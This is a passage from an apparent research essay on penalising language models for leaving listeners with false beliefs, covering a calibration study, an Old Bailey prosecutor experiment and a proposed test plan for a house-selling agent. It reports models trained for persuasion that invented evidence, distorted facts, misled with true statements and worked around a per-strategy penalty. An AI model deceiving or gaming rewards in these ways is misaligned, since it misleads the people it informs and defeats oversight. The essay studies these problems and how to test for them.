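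An earlier experiment tested a similar reward on people. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make accurate forecasts. The model receives a general request, such as to write a paragraph about a topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to give probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is

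ln(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

which is the log score with its sign reversed, so the writer does best to pass on its own uncertainty.

Before reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues taught the model to express uncertainty. They sampled many answers to each request and had another model summarise them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tuned the original model on these summaries. During reinforcement learning, they used simulated forecasts in place of a human reader's.

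In evaluations with human and simulated readers, the trained version of Llama 2 7B was significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for writing biographies, which the training had not covered. The model also had to inform readers without seeing the exact question they would be asked, which makes it harder to earn the reward by listing a few memorised facts.

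Compared with the house experiment, this is better evidence that a reward for accurate beliefs can help real people. But it doesn't test a penalty against a competing incentive, because the writer gained nothing if readers were wrong.

### Penalising a prosecutor's methods

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with a strong competing incentive, in which the penalty applied to the speaker's methods rather than the listener's false beliefs. A model plays the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tries to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It has a fixed set of evidence, so an auditor can check whether it has invented any. The experiment used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing.

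The juror states a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. Without a penalty, the prosecutor's reward is the rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for writing in the correct format. With a stubborn juror, whose starting probability is 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although none of the trials in the collection is later than 1913.

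Wei and colleagues then used the reward

final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × (number of different forbidden strategies used)

with the same format bonus. The 11 forbidden strategies include inventing evidence, misrepresenting it, threatening the juror and telling the juror what to believe. The penalised prosecutors also had definitions of all the allowed and forbidden strategies in their prompts. Some first learned to imitate dialogues in which GPT-5.4-mini had used no forbidden strategies. The table shows changes over the course of reinforcement learning, for the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models in that order.

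| Training | Forbidden strategies per case | Rise in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | up by more than 25% | +76%, +132% |
| Penalty | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| Imitation, then penalty | −72%, −60% | +31%, +49% |

The penalty more than halved the forbidden behaviour. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. Instructions and imitation alone reduced forbidden strategies at first, but reinforcement learning for persuasion brought them back, even when the model's written reasoning referred to the rules.

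Most of the reduction came from less use of coercive methods, such as dictating the juror's verdict. Distortion of the facts was harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty applies once for each kind of strategy, however many claims are invented. A prosecutor that invents six pieces of evidence loses 0.3, the same as one that invents a single piece. Penalising each invented claim would correct this.

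The penalty also doesn't apply to true statements that mislead. A prosecutor can present only the incriminating evidence without being penalised. The 31 allowed strategies include framing, priming, time pressure and telling people things that confirm what they already believe. A false-belief penalty could cover some of these cases. A program could check the juror's beliefs about what the evidence file contains, because the file is fixed, even though nobody can supply the true answer about guilt in a trial from 1804.

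As training without a penalty went on, the models became worse at telling whether a claim came from the evidence, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. Wei and colleagues therefore added training in identifying invented claims. The models' accuracy became almost perfect, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The prosecutor was still rewarded for persuasion, so it had no incentive to leave out claims it could identify as false.

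The pattern held when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror, and in Abdulhai and colleagues' house and nutrition tasks. But the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made invented evidence unusually effective. A more suspicious juror would probably have rewarded it less. No human played the juror, and during training one model served as both juror and auditor. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, but they could already see the verdicts when they checked them.

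### Testing a penalised model

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a model with a penalty for listeners' false beliefs and then measured the beliefs of real people. In related work, *BASIS* (2026) rewards a model for correctly inferring what a user believes, and Wang and colleagues' Mind2Dialogue project teaches assistants to respond to users' states of mind. Neither penalises a model for leaving a user with false beliefs, and a model that better understands a user's beliefs could use that understanding to inform or mislead the user.

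A designer would therefore have to do the testing. The following tests for the house seller are ordered from least to most expensive. In each one, the designer should record the squared error of the buyer's beliefs and the shares of suited and unsuited buyers who come. The designer should also use a current model, set the failure thresholds before training, and repeat each training run several times from different random starting points.

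1. *Train an unpenalised seller.* Use the same model, algorithm and number of steps, with λ at zero. The penalty fails if buyers are no better informed by the penalised seller. If the unpenalised seller doesn't sell more than it did before training, the experiment itself has failed, because the penalty had nothing to oppose. The training code needs checking too. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the well-known result by Wen and colleagues to major bugs. After correcting them in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims, so the rises in human error that Wen and colleagues reported now deserve much less weight.

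2. *Vary λ.* Train sellers at a quarter of the calculated threshold, at the threshold and at four times the threshold. False beliefs should fall as the weight rises. The test fails if they don't, or if suited buyers stop coming before the false beliefs have fallen to the level that a plain, honest description leaves. In that case no weight gives an acceptable seller, and the designer has to change the task reward or the belief model.

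3. *Change the facts.* Begin with houses that reverse the listed features. A seller that goes on describing the training house has failed. Then give the seller private information about things the penalty never covered, such as damp or a planned road, and ask buyers about them afterwards. If buyers are more often wrong about these than after talking to the unpenalised seller, the penalty has moved the deception elsewhere. If the error is the same for both sellers, the training has not generalised, and the designer can claim an improvement only for the facts on the list.

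4. *Look for misleading truths.* In an example by Abdulhai and colleagues, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent replies that it has a "vibrant, responsive panel that feels intuitive and modern". The customer wrongly concludes that it does. Count the dialogues in which a fact-checker finds no false statement but the buyer ends up with a false belief. Suppose that, without the penalty, false statements mislead 30 buyers in 100 and true ones mislead 10, and that with it the figures are 5 and 25. The total has fallen from 40 to 30, but the seller has mostly changed its method. A rise of this kind counts as failure even when the total falls.

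5. *Change the listener.* Replace both the model that plays the buyer and the one that estimates the buyer's beliefs, and include buyers who reason in different ways. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains simulated listeners to follow mathematical models of how people update their beliefs. One of these models raises the strength of the evidence to a power, which is 1 for an ideal reasoner. If a message makes a feature four times as likely and the buyer starts at 50 per cent, the ideal reasoner reaches 80 per cent. With a power of 0.5 the buyer reaches 67 per cent, and with 1.5, 89 per cent. A reasonable threshold for failure is that less than half of the original improvement survives with any of the new listeners.

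6. *Use people.* Let participants talk to the penalised or the unpenalised seller, decide whether to visit, and then state their probabilities, with payment for good decisions and accurate beliefs. If individual squared errors vary by about 0.3, about 140 people in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the average from 0.25 to 0.15. Simulated buyers are a poor substitute at this stage. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgements of persuasion and its actual effect on people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer who stops resisting under pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. The penalty fails if the people who talked to the penalised seller are no better informed, however well simulated buyers did.

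The test with people should also record how convincing each lie is, because a model can lie less often and still do as much harm. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning for honesty raised the success rate of lies from 41 to 76 per cent in conversations where the model had no incentive to deceive. If a seller's lies fell from 40 to 25 per 100 conversations but their success rate rose as it did there, the number of successful lies would rise from about 16 to 19.
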